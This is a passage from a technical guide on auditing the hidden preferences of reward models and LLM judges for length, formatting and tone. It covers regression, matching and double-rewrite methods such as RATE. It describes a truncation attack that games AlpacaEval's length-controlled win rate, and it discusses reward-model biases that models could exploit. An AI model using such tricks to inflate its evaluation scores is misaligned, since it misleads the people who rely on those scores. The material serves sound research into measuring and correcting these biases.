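$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\eta + \delta\,(T_A - T_B) + \gamma\,(S_A - S_B)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The covariates are the differences in trait and quality between the two responses. The task's fixed effect cancels because both responses answer the same task. The constant $\eta$ accounts for any tendency to choose the response that comes first. If $\delta$ is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 0, the judge chooses the response with the trait in about 60% of comparisons between equally good responses.

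### Reward scores and text features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applied the linear version to a small open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Their data were 160,800 pairs of dialogues published by Anthropic, in each of which a person had chosen the better of two versions. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every dialogue as having or lacking each of 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the reward model was supposed to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that it might have learned to reward by accident. The equation was

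$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $r(t_i)$ is the reward for one dialogue in pair $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the pair's own constant, and $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the dialogue has feature $\tau$. The paper calls the coefficient $\beta_\tau$ the feature's "imprint". It is the number of points by which the reward is higher for a dialogue with the feature than for one without it, given the same prompt and the same other labels.

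Because each constant covers only two dialogues, this is equivalent to regressing the difference in reward on the differences in labels. On its own, a pair provides information about the imprint of harmlessness only if one dialogue is harmless and the other is not. GPT-4 Turbo gave both dialogues the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so the estimates of the target imprints depend on a much smaller sample than the full set of pairs.

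Revel and colleagues compared the reward model with an earlier version that OpenAssistant had not yet trained on Anthropic's data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Rewards in the later version ran from −8.5 to 6.2, so its imprint of eloquence was between 5% and 6% of the range.

The two target labels serve as the primary score here, so the 0.81 points for eloquence are a candidate hidden preference. But a yes-or-no label is a crude measure of helpfulness. GPT-4 Turbo may label two answers helpful when the eloquent one is clearly more useful, and the regression then attributes the difference to eloquence. The same model labelled both the traits and quality, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed with a different labeller.

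They also used logistic regression to predict when the reward model would disagree with the human choice, which happened in 26% of pairs. Disagreement was more likely when the response people had rejected was eloquent or positive in tone. The reward model may value eloquence more than people do, but noisy human choices could produce the same pattern. Noise is a plausible part of the explanation, because manual checks showed that the two dialogues in a pair were often indistinguishable.

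### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In 2024 the judge and the baseline were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and win rates depended heavily on answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own standard answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

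Their remedy was a logistic regression with three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\kappa_x\Big).$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between model $m$ and baseline $b$. The second depends on the difference in length between their answers, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation. The function $\tanh$ flattens out for large inputs, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The third term accounts for the difficulty $\kappa_x$ of instruction $x$, which may affect some models more than others. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. This average estimates what the win rate would have been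 if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

This correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Over 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human judges, increased from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison has a bootstrap $p$-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. Researchers still use the measure. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a training method, reports both raw win rates and length-controlled ones computed with the same regression.

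The leaderboard removes the effect of length from the results it publishes, but an auditor wants to measure that effect, $\phi_m$. If $\phi_m$ is 1 and one of two otherwise equal answers is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the judge prefers the longer answer 68% of the time. However, the equation holds fixed only the two models' general strength and the difficulty of the instruction, and it has no measure of how good each answer is. If a model writes more when it knows more, its longer answers will also be better, and $\phi_m$ will include some legitimate credit for quality.

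Dubois and colleagues also fitted $\phi_m$ separately for each of more than 120 models, so that adding a model would not change the published results of the others. This produces more than 120 estimates of one judge's preference for length. If they differ widely, either something other than that preference must be affecting them, or the preference must depend on the kind of long answer. An auditor would need a single coefficient for all models, or at least an average, and ideally a primary score for each answer.

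### Voters' taste for length and formatting

In Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The voters are people rather than graders, but their choices are the same kind of data that developers use to train reward models. The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, in which each model has a strength $\beta$. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, added four style features to it:

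$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\Big).$$

The features $f_k$ are the counts of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in the answer. Dividing by the sum makes the comparison relative. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

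The main output is again a ranking of models adjusted for style. In August 2024 the adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also published the style coefficients, which can be read directly as the voters' preferences: 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If a unit of $z_k$ is one standard deviation, a one-unit lead in length gave a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, and a one-unit lead in lists gave it a 51% chance.

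These figures control for the average strength of the two models and the other three style features, but not for the quality of the two answers. LMSYS acknowledged this and gave the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which may be longer and more often correct. Some of the 0.249 is therefore probably a preference for better answers. The group said it wanted to run randomised trials to isolate the effects of length and formatting.

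The site, now called Arena, still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding style-control features as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later extension that adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment. Scale AI has adopted style control for a competing leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which is unrelated to the *SEAL* paper.

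Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena returned its search leaderboard to the standard Bradley–Terry model by default, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A coefficient from one kind of task may therefore not apply to another. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such coefficients depend on the audit distribution as well as on the grader.

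In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from the 10% of one-model chats that it had been turning into contests between two randomly chosen models. It had found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation, so it added a feature for each tendency to the regression. Arena did this to protect the ranking, but an auditor could use the two coefficients as estimates of the biases.

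### Where the estimates fail

Regression assumes a particular shape for the relationship between quality and score. Suppose a model has written 300 programs, and a grader gives 2 points to those that pass no tests and 8 points to all others, whatever their length.

| Tests passed | Grader's score | Long programs | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Half | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 8 | 80 | 20 |

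The raw gap between long and short programs is 3.3 points. An auditor who enters the share of tests passed as a single number assumes that going from none to half raises the score as much as going from half to all. A straight line is too low for the programs that pass half the tests and too high for the rest. Because 80% of the programs that pass half are long, compared with 50% of the rest, least squares reduces these errors by giving length a positive coefficient. The estimated preference is then 1.1 points, when there is none. Giving each of the three levels its own constant brings the estimate to exactly zero. With a continuous primary score, the auditor can use bands or a flexible curve instead.

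When the trait is a quantity such as length, the regression must also assume a shape for its effect. AlpacaEval's formula treats a 20-token difference the same whether the answers are very short or long, and Arena's does not. Neither choice is obviously right. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that AlpacaEval's correction leaves some sensitivity to length, since changing the target length given to one small model moved its length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. Some of that change may reflect a real difference in quality, because an answer can be too short to be useful, so the result does not prove that the formula is wrong.

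A second problem is that regression extrapolates its fitted line to tasks that have no matched answers. Dubois and colleagues showed the danger by attacking their own leaderboard. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the answers were then very short and lost, while the few of normal length won. An unguarded regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were normal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

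To limit this, they added a penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the fit attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only then to length. The penalty brought the figure down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. It also pulls the length coefficient towards zero, which is sensible on a leaderboard but would make an audit understate the judge's preference.

A model can produce a similar pattern without cheating if it answers briefly whenever it doesn't know the answer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check whether each model has given both long and short answers, and that this may have distorted some of the paper's own results. It suggests prompting models for longer or shorter answers when one kind is missing.

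Correlated features cause a different problem. If answers with many lists are nearly always long, there are few answers from which to estimate the effect of lists at a given length. The usual diagnostic is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one feature that the other features predict. The standard error of the feature's coefficient grows with the square root of this factor. If length and number of lists have a correlation of 0.95, the factor is about 10, and each coefficient's standard error is 3.2 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. A slightly different sample could then give a large positive coefficient for lists and a negative one for length, or the reverse, even though their combined effect hardly changes.

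Revel and colleagues removed features with a variance inflation factor above 5, meaning that the other features predicted more than 80% of their variation. This makes the remaining coefficients more precise, but they also absorb some of the effect of the removed features. For example, LMSYS's coefficient for lists was 0.031 when the regression controlled for length and 0.111 when it didn't, because answers with lists tend to be longer. An auditor who reported only the larger figure could easily blame formatting for what is mostly a preference for longer answers.

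### Regression or matching

Regression makes better use of a small sample than matching does. Every response helps to estimate the effect of quality, even if it has no close counterpart. Adjusting for a sixth characteristic adds one coefficient, whereas exact matching on six characteristics can eliminate almost all the pairs. Regression also works for traits that come in degrees. For example, an auditor can regress on the number of words without choosing a cut-off between long and short.

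Matched pairs are easier to check than a regression coefficient because a reader can look at 20 of them and judge whether they are equally good. A regression also needs the grader's scores from the start, so an auditor may be tempted to try several equations and keep the most striking result. The choice of covariates can change the result substantially. Claude 3 Opus was 16th on the unadjusted Arena ranking, 14th after adjustment for length alone, 8th after adjustment for formatting alone, and 10th after adjustment for both. An auditor should therefore fix the covariates in advance or report all the versions.

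Exact matching compares only responses with the same primary score, so it avoids error from the shape of the curve. Regression can make that error, but it can also remove the small differences in quality that remain within a caliper. Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with a simple stratification, which averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. The regression agreed better with Chatbot Arena (0.98 against 0.95) and varied less when models were instructed to be concise or verbose (10% against 15%). The truncation attack raised the stratified win rate by 40.8 points and the regression's by 8.5. The stratification used only two bands, one of which can be almost empty, so these results are weak evidence against careful matching.

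An auditor can also combine the methods by forming matched pairs first and then regressing the difference in the grader's scores on the remaining difference in primary score:

$$G^{+}_{tj} - G^{-}_{tj} = \delta + \gamma\,\big(S^{+}_{tj} - S^{-}_{tj}\big) + \varepsilon_{tj}.$$

The constant $\delta$ is the estimated preference at zero difference in quality. In the earlier caliper example, the false 0.2-point preference came from a difference in quality, so this regression would estimate a preference of zero. Because the caliper keeps the quality differences small, a straight line only has to be accurate over a short range. The standard errors must still be clustered by task.

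## Rewriting a response to change one trait

Matching and regression both rely on responses that a model happened to write. If every correct answer to a problem is long, neither method can show how the grader would score a correct short one. An auditor can instead have a language model, the rewriter, shorten a long correct answer while changing as little else as possible. The auditor then compares the grader's scores for the two versions, which are called a counterfactual pair.

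The instructions to the rewriter can be brief. For their method RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter but change nothing else. In a more detailed prompt, Wang and colleagues also told the rewriter to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the change required otherwise. For some mechanical traits, such as extra spaces between words, a few lines of code can make the change exactly.

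### The average treatment effect and its variants

Let $Y(1)$ be a response with the trait and $Y(0)$ the same response without it. The average treatment effect is

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[G(X, Y(1)) - G(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $G$ is the grader's score. A sampled response is only one of the two versions, and the rewriter has to supply the other.

The average can also cover only the responses that originally had the trait ($T=1$), or only those that lacked it ($T=0$). Statisticians call these the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU):

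$$\mathrm{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[G(X, Y(1)) - G(X, Y(0)) \mid T=1\big], \qquad \mathrm{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[G(X, Y(1)) - G(X, Y(0)) \mid T=0\big].$$

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average score that responses with the trait would lose if it were removed. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average score that the other responses would gain if it were added. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of the two, weighted by the share of responses in each group.

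A trait's average effect on the score can be measured over responses that have the trait (the ATT), responses that lack it (the ATU), or all responses (the ATE). These averages differ when the grader's preference depends on something that also affects where the trait appears. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point for lists in how-to guides and nothing for them elsewhere. If how-to guides make up 80% of the responses with lists and 10% of those without, the ATT is 0.8 points and the ATU is 0.1. If a quarter of all responses have lists, the ATE is about 0.28. For a developer who wants to know how much a model would gain by adding lists to the responses that lack them, the relevant figure is the ATU.

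For some traits, "everything else stays the same" is hard to define. Making an answer longer, for example, also adds content. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines an ideal counterfactual as the answer that would have resulted from changing one attribute, including that attribute's effects on other features. The paper treats these counterfactuals as intractable to generate and approximates them with rewrites.

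The auditor has to decide which accompanying changes count as part of the trait. The instructions "make this longer by adding examples" and "make this longer by repeating its points" produce different changes, and a grader may reward one and penalise the other. Reber and colleagues consider some ambiguity unavoidable and recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until they produce the intended change.

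### Why a single rewrite is biased

Comparing each original with its rewrite usually doesn't isolate the trait's effect, because the rewriter changes other things too, even when the instructions forbid it. When GPT-4o shortened film reviews for Reber and colleagues, it also removed stray HTML tags. It corrected spelling, tidied the formatting and made casual answers slightly more formal.

Suppose length has no effect on a reward model's score, but tidiness adds 0.4 points, and the rewriter tidies every response it touches. A short response gains 0.4 points when the rewriter lengthens it, so length seems to raise the score. A long response also gains 0.4 points when the rewriter shortens it, so length seems to lower the score. These errors cancel in the average treatment effect (ATE) if half the responses are short. If 80% are short, the single-rewrite estimate is $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times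 0.4 = 0.24$ points, although the true effect is zero.

Wang and colleagues define a counterfactual pair as two rewrites of one response, one with the attribute and one without. To save money, though, they used the original as the version without the attribute, because most originals lacked it. Their estimates can therefore include a reward for any tidying that the rewriter did. They also require that a gold judge disfavour the attribute, which gives some protection against mistaking tidying for the attribute's effect, since the judge would probably score tidier text higher too. But this does not correct the size of the reward difference.

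### Rewriting twice

RATE removes this bias by comparing two rewritten versions. If the original is long, the rewriter shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. The auditor compares these two texts and ignores the original's score. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, t)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that has the trait if $t=1$ and lacks it if $t=0$. The estimated effect for response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ is

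$$\hat\tau_i = \begin{cases} G\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - G\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the trait,}\\[4pt] G\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - G\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The mean of $\hat\tau_i$ over responses that had the trait estimates the ATT, the mean over the others estimates the ATU, and the mean over all responses estimates the ATE. In the tidiness example, both versions are tidy, so the 0.4 points appear in both scores and cancel.

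Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. They describe a response as $Y(T, Z, \xi)$. $Z$ stands for features that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language, and $\xi$ for features it may change by accident, such as spelling and word choice. The first assumption is that the accidental changes make a separate contribution to the score:

$$G\big(x, Y(T,Z,\xi)\big) = g(x,T,Z) + h(x,\xi).$$

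The second is that each rewrite replaces $\xi$ with a random draw from a fixed distribution that depends on the rewriter but not on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the trait.

Take a response that has the trait, with $Z=z$. The first rewrite is $Y(0,z,\xi')$ and the second is $Y(1,z,\xi'')$. Their expected difference in score is

$$g(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi'')] - g(x,0,z) - \mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi')] = g(x,1,z) - g(x,0,z).$$

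The two expectations cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution. This leaves the effect the auditor wants, because both responses in a perfect counterfactual pair would share the original's $\xi$, and its contribution would cancel too. The argument for responses without the trait is the same with the steps reversed. If the scores are bounded and the responses are an independent random sample that can include responses with and without the trait, the estimates are unbiased and their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

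The method also works with an LLM judge that only chooses between two responses. The auditor shows the judge the two rewritten versions and records how often it picks the one with the trait.

### Tests on film reviews

One of RATE's tests uses film reviews from IMDB and an arbitrary trait, whether the review starts with a vowel. The scores come from ArmoRM, an open-source reward model. In the samples that Reber and colleagues print, the reviews that start with a vowel also contain scrambled words, which the rewriter corrects:

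| Start of the original review | Original's score | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the tilte I write" | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| "Up until the last 20 minutes, I aws" | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| "Imagine that you aer asked" | 0.064 | 0.096 | 0.095 |

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives an average effect of −0.021, which would suggest that ArmoRM gives lower scores to responses that start with a vowel. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives about 0.0001. Typo correction explains most of the difference between the two estimates, because both rewrites keep the corrected spelling.

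However, the first two rewrites begin "In the title" and "Until", so the rewriter did not remove the opening vowel. The double-rewrite estimate is close to zero for these reviews partly because there was no change to measure. The third review is a better illustration because its first rewrite begins with a consonant ("Picture being asked"). Its single-rewrite estimate is −0.032 and its double-rewrite estimate is −0.001.

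Another experiment used DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, as a reward model that scores how positive a review is. Reber and colleagues assumed that length has almost no effect on this score, because the classifier is very accurate and making a review longer should not make it more positive. They built 11 datasets in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

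Each dataset had 9,374 reviews according to the paper's chart, but the counts in the final version add up to 9,148 after reviews too long for the classifier were removed. If a perfect classifier scored positive reviews 1 and negative reviews 0, the raw gap between long and short reviews would be 0 in the first dataset, 0.5 when 75% of positive and 25% of negative reviews are long, and 1 in the last. The naive estimate grew in this way as the correlation increased, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

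Matching on sentiment would have failed on the last dataset, which has no short positive or long negative reviews, but rewriting can create them. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can change a review's length without reversing its sentiment, and that the correlation between length and sentiment doesn't mislead RATE. It is weaker evidence that RATE handles rewriting errors in other features, such as added detail, because a sentiment classifier largely ignores them and an ordinary reward model may not.

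Reber and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. They estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score across samples in which helpful responses were increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, but both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, the double-rewrite estimate more so. Because the true effect is unknown, the experiment can show whether an estimate resists correlations in the sample, but not whether it is accurate. An estimate that was too high by the same amount in every sample would also look stable.

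### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive method with RATE on three open-source reward models. They expressed each effect in standard deviations so that they could compare models with different score ranges.

The naive method estimated a larger length preference for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the model's length bias may have been overreported because longer responses in the evaluation data also differ in other ways. Their claim covers only this model and does not mean that length has no effect on reward model scores in general. But it implies that a published length bias based on a raw difference in means could be mostly an artefact. An auditor can check this by rewriting the same responses.

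NCSOFT designed its OffsetBias model to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including length bias. RATE indicates that OffsetBias removed the length bias but also introduced a penalty for complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and no comparable penalty for complexity.

The estimates for these models also depended heavily on whether responses were rewritten once or twice. Reber and colleagues print eight answers from ELI5, a set of simple explanations of complicated subjects, with ArmoRM's score for each version. For the four short originals, the average estimated effect of length is 0.029 with a single rewrite and 0.004 with a double rewrite. For the four long ones, the averages are 0.009 and almost exactly zero. Eight answers are too few to estimate ArmoRM's preference, but they show how a single rewrite can make a small effect look several times larger.

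### When errors depend on direction

RATE's second assumption is doubtful for length. To lengthen an answer, a rewriter has to add material, such as an example or an explanation. To shorten it, the rewriter has to remove something, perhaps a useful caveat. Let $a_1$ be the average contribution to the score of the accidental features after a rewrite that adds the trait, and $a_0$ their average contribution after one that removes it. The expected double-rewrite estimate is then

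$$\text{true effect} + (a_1 - a_0).$$

If the added examples raise the grader's score by 0.3 points and the lost caveats lower it by 0.2, RATE's estimate of the preference for length will be 0.5 points too high. Sampling more responses or averaging the ATT and ATU will not fix this, because both estimates contain the same error.

The results for the eight ELI5 answers are consistent with this kind of problem. Rewriting a short answer to be longer and then shorter again raised its score by 0.025 on average, while rewriting a long answer to be shorter and then longer again lowered it by 0.009. The shortening step may have removed content that the rewriter could not restore. Alternatively, the long originals may have been better written than the short ones, which would not violate the assumption. The sample is too small to distinguish these explanations.

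Double rewriting fails more clearly on a HelpSteer response about treatments for anxiety. The rewriter was asked to make the response less helpful and reduced it to "There are pills and talking." It was then asked to make that version helpful again and produced a request for more details about pills. ArmoRM scored the original 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate for this response is slightly negative, which would mean that helpfulness lowered the score. The single-rewrite estimate, 0.117, is much more believable. The rewriter did not see the user's prompt in these experiments, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for traits such as helpfulness.

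*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence, from a larger set of rewrites, about whether adding a trait has a different effect from removing it. The researchers trained a model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, then tested each explanation by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one combination of explainer and reward model, additions succeeded in 65% of cases and removals in 59%. Additions succeeded more often than removals in eight of the nine combinations that used the fully trained explainers.

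This pattern is expected if rewriting tends to improve a text whatever the instruction, because the improvement makes adding a behaviour more likely to raise the score and removing one less likely to lower it. The pattern could also arise if weak responses have more room to improve, or if a behaviour is harder to remove completely than to add. He and colleagues compared originals with single rewrites, so their results don't show how much error would remain after a second rewrite.

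An auditor can test the assumption by rewriting a third time. The first and third rewrites of a long answer are both short, and under RATE's assumptions they have the same expected score. If the third scores lower on average, the rewriter is losing something of value each time it lengthens an answer and shortens it again. Equal scores would not prove the assumption, since a rewriter could add the same padding every time it lengthens an answer.

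*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting reward models that uses several other safeguards. For verbosity and emojis, it subtracts the change produced by a matched control rewrite from that produced by the rewrite of interest. For length, it checks that lengthening and shortening move the reward model's internal representation by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions. It also compares the changes that rewriting produces with the differences between naturally occurring responses. These checks can reveal a problem, but they could miss a rewriter that adds useful information when lengthening and removes an equal amount when shortening.

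The assumption that accidental changes have a separate, additive effect can also fail. Suppose a grader adds half a point for a confident tone in polished prose and nothing in sloppy prose. If most of the responses the auditor sampled are sloppy but the rewriter polishes everything, RATE will estimate an effect of half a point, which is correct for polished text but too high for the sample.

### Re-scoring both versions

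Even a careful rewrite can change the primary score. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of answers to everyday questions, it sometimes changed the facts too. It turned one answer about what a criminal justice degree can do for its holder into one about what the degree can't do, and ArmoRM's score dropped from 0.107 to 0.039. The score rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. An auditor who looked only at the scores might conclude that the reward model strongly favours a positive tone, when it may just be penalising a false statement. The second rewrite does not correct this error, because only one of the two versions contains the false statement.

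To hold the primary score fixed, the auditor has to measure it again for both the original and the rewrite. For code, the auditor runs the tests on both versions. For a chatbot response, human raters or a gold judge can score both versions without knowing which is which. The auditor then keeps only pairs whose primary scores are equal or differ by less than a set tolerance, called a caliper.

A rewrite meant to change only an answer's length can also change whether the answer is correct, so the measured effect may include the grader's reward for correctness. Suppose a rewriter lengthens 100 answers. Twenty change from wrong to right because the rewriter works through the problem again, ten change from right to wrong, and 70 stay equally correct. If the grader gives 4 points for correctness and 0.5 for the added length, the average effect over all 100 is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.9$ points.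 Over the 70 it is 0.5, which is the hidden preference. The 0.9 points are the rewrites' total effect on the score, but 0.4 of them come from the net gain of ten correct answers.

Discarding pairs also limits the audit to answers that keep their quality when rewritten, and these may mostly be answers to easy questions. An auditor should report how many pairs the filter removed and what kind of questions they came from, as with tasks that supply no matches.

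A noisy primary score makes the filter discard well-matched pairs. Suppose two versions are equally good, but each human rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the ratings then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 5-point caliper will discard 48% of such pairs. Averaging several ratings for each version reduces the loss.

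A rewrite can also leave the primary score unchanged by making two changes that offset each other. For example, a rewriter may remove a useful caveat while shortening an answer and also improve its grammar, so that raters give both versions the same score. A reward model that gives grammar more weight than the raters do will score the shorter version higher, even if length has no effect on its score. An auditor can reduce this risk by also requiring the versions to match on separate measures, such as accuracy and readability, though each added requirement excludes more pairs. Alternatively, the auditor can keep every pair and regress the difference in the grader's score on the difference in primary score, as with matched responses.

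He et al. use a looser filter when they create training data to correct a reward model. They add a suspected bias to the response that people rejected, then check that the bias is present and that the preferred response is still substantively better. This is enough for teaching the reward model to rank the two responses correctly, but it would not be enough for measuring a preference, because the rewrite can make the rejected response considerably better or worse without changing the ranking.

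The auditor must check the primary score and also that the rewrite changed the trait. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check whether their rewrites had the intended trait. For 16 of their 17 candidate biases, at least 91% of the rewrites did. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, which appeared in 30% of the originals and 77% of the rewrites. The average difference between an original and its rewrite therefore reflects less than half of the effect of adding this trait.

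They also had GPT-5 mini rate how well each pair isolated the attribute, and most pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10. But GPT-5 mini was one of the three models they used as rewriters to limit the influence of any one model's tendencies, so it was partly rating its own rewrites. In a more independent check, a language model guessed the attribute from example pairs, and its guess was usually close to the true description. This suggests that the attribute was the most noticeable difference within the pairs, though smaller differences may also have affected the reward.

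### Rewritten and sampled pairs

Rewriting works even for traits that a model rarely produces. If one response in 10,000 contains triple spaces, an auditor would have to sample a huge number of responses to find matched pairs, but can add triple spaces to as many responses as needed. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o.

Rewritten pairs also give more precise estimates than sampled pairs, because the two versions share most of their content. Suppose a grader's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores of two sampled responses to the same task have a correlation of 0.2, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the scores of the two versions in a rewritten pair have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The auditor would need eight times as many sampled pairs as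 rewritten pairs to get the same standard error.

However, rewritten responses can be unlike anything a model would normally write. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites turned "always the same size" into "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, and models trained for safety tended not to make responses less helpful when asked. RATE also compares two texts in the rewriter's style, and a reward model may score a trait differently in GPT-4o's prose than in the prose of the model it will train. Using that model as the rewriter would make the style more realistic, if it can follow the instructions.

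Sampled pairs avoid these problems because the model wrote both responses without being told to change anything. But two independently written responses can differ in reasoning, tone and choice of examples as well as in the trait, and the primary score may not reflect all of those differences.

Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that success on rewritten pairs may not carry over to natural ones. They further trained five reward models on counterfactual pairs, then tested them on a benchmark of rewritten responses and on 1,000 pairs of unedited chatbot responses in which people had preferred the shorter one. Four models improved on both tests. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, improved from about 58% to 62% on the rewritten responses but fell from 51% to 48% on the unedited ones. The two tests also cover different biases and prompts, so rewriting is only one possible reason for the difference.

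If the budget allows, an auditor can use both matched samples and rewritten pairs on the same tasks. If the matched samples show a preference of 0.5 points for long answers and the rewritten pairs show 0.1, the long samples may be better in ways the primary score doesn't capture. Or the rewriter may have lengthened the answers with padding, while the model's own long answers contain extra reasoning that the grader rewards. Reading a few dozen pairs of each kind will often show which explanation is more likely.

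## Confounds that survive matching

Matched samples can show a larger preference than rewritten pairs partly because the matched responses may not be equally good. Two responses with identical primary scores can differ in quality if the score contains errors, is too coarse to distinguish them or omits something that matters. Epidemiologists use the term "residual confounding" for a difference that remains after matching or adjustment. It can lead an audit to find a preference that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

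### Noise in the primary score

Suppose the long answers to a task have a mean quality of 6 points and the short ones 5, and human raters score every answer with some random error. An auditor pairs a long answer with a short one because both received 5.5. That score is below average for a long answer and above average for a short one, so the raters probably underrated the long answer and overrated the short one. The long answer is therefore probably better.

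To work out how much better, write the primary score as $S = Q + e$, where $Q$ is true quality and $e$ is the error. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true quality:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Assume that quality is normally distributed, with mean $\mu_1$ among responses with the trait, mean $\mu_0$ among the others, and the same variance in both groups. Assume also that the errors are normal, average zero, have the same variance in both groups and don't depend on quality. The expected quality of a response is then a weighted average of its own score and its group's mean:

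$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s,\, T=t] = \rho\, s + (1-\rho)\,\mu_t.$$

When two responses have the same score $s$, the first term cancels, and the difference in their expected quality is

$$(1-\rho)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

With a reliability of 0.7, a long answer and a short answer that are both rated 5.5 have expected qualities of 5.65 and 5.35. The difference is 0.3 points at every rating. A grader that gives one point for each point of quality and ignores length will therefore score the long answers 0.3 points higher on average, and the audit will show a preference for length that the grader doesn't have.

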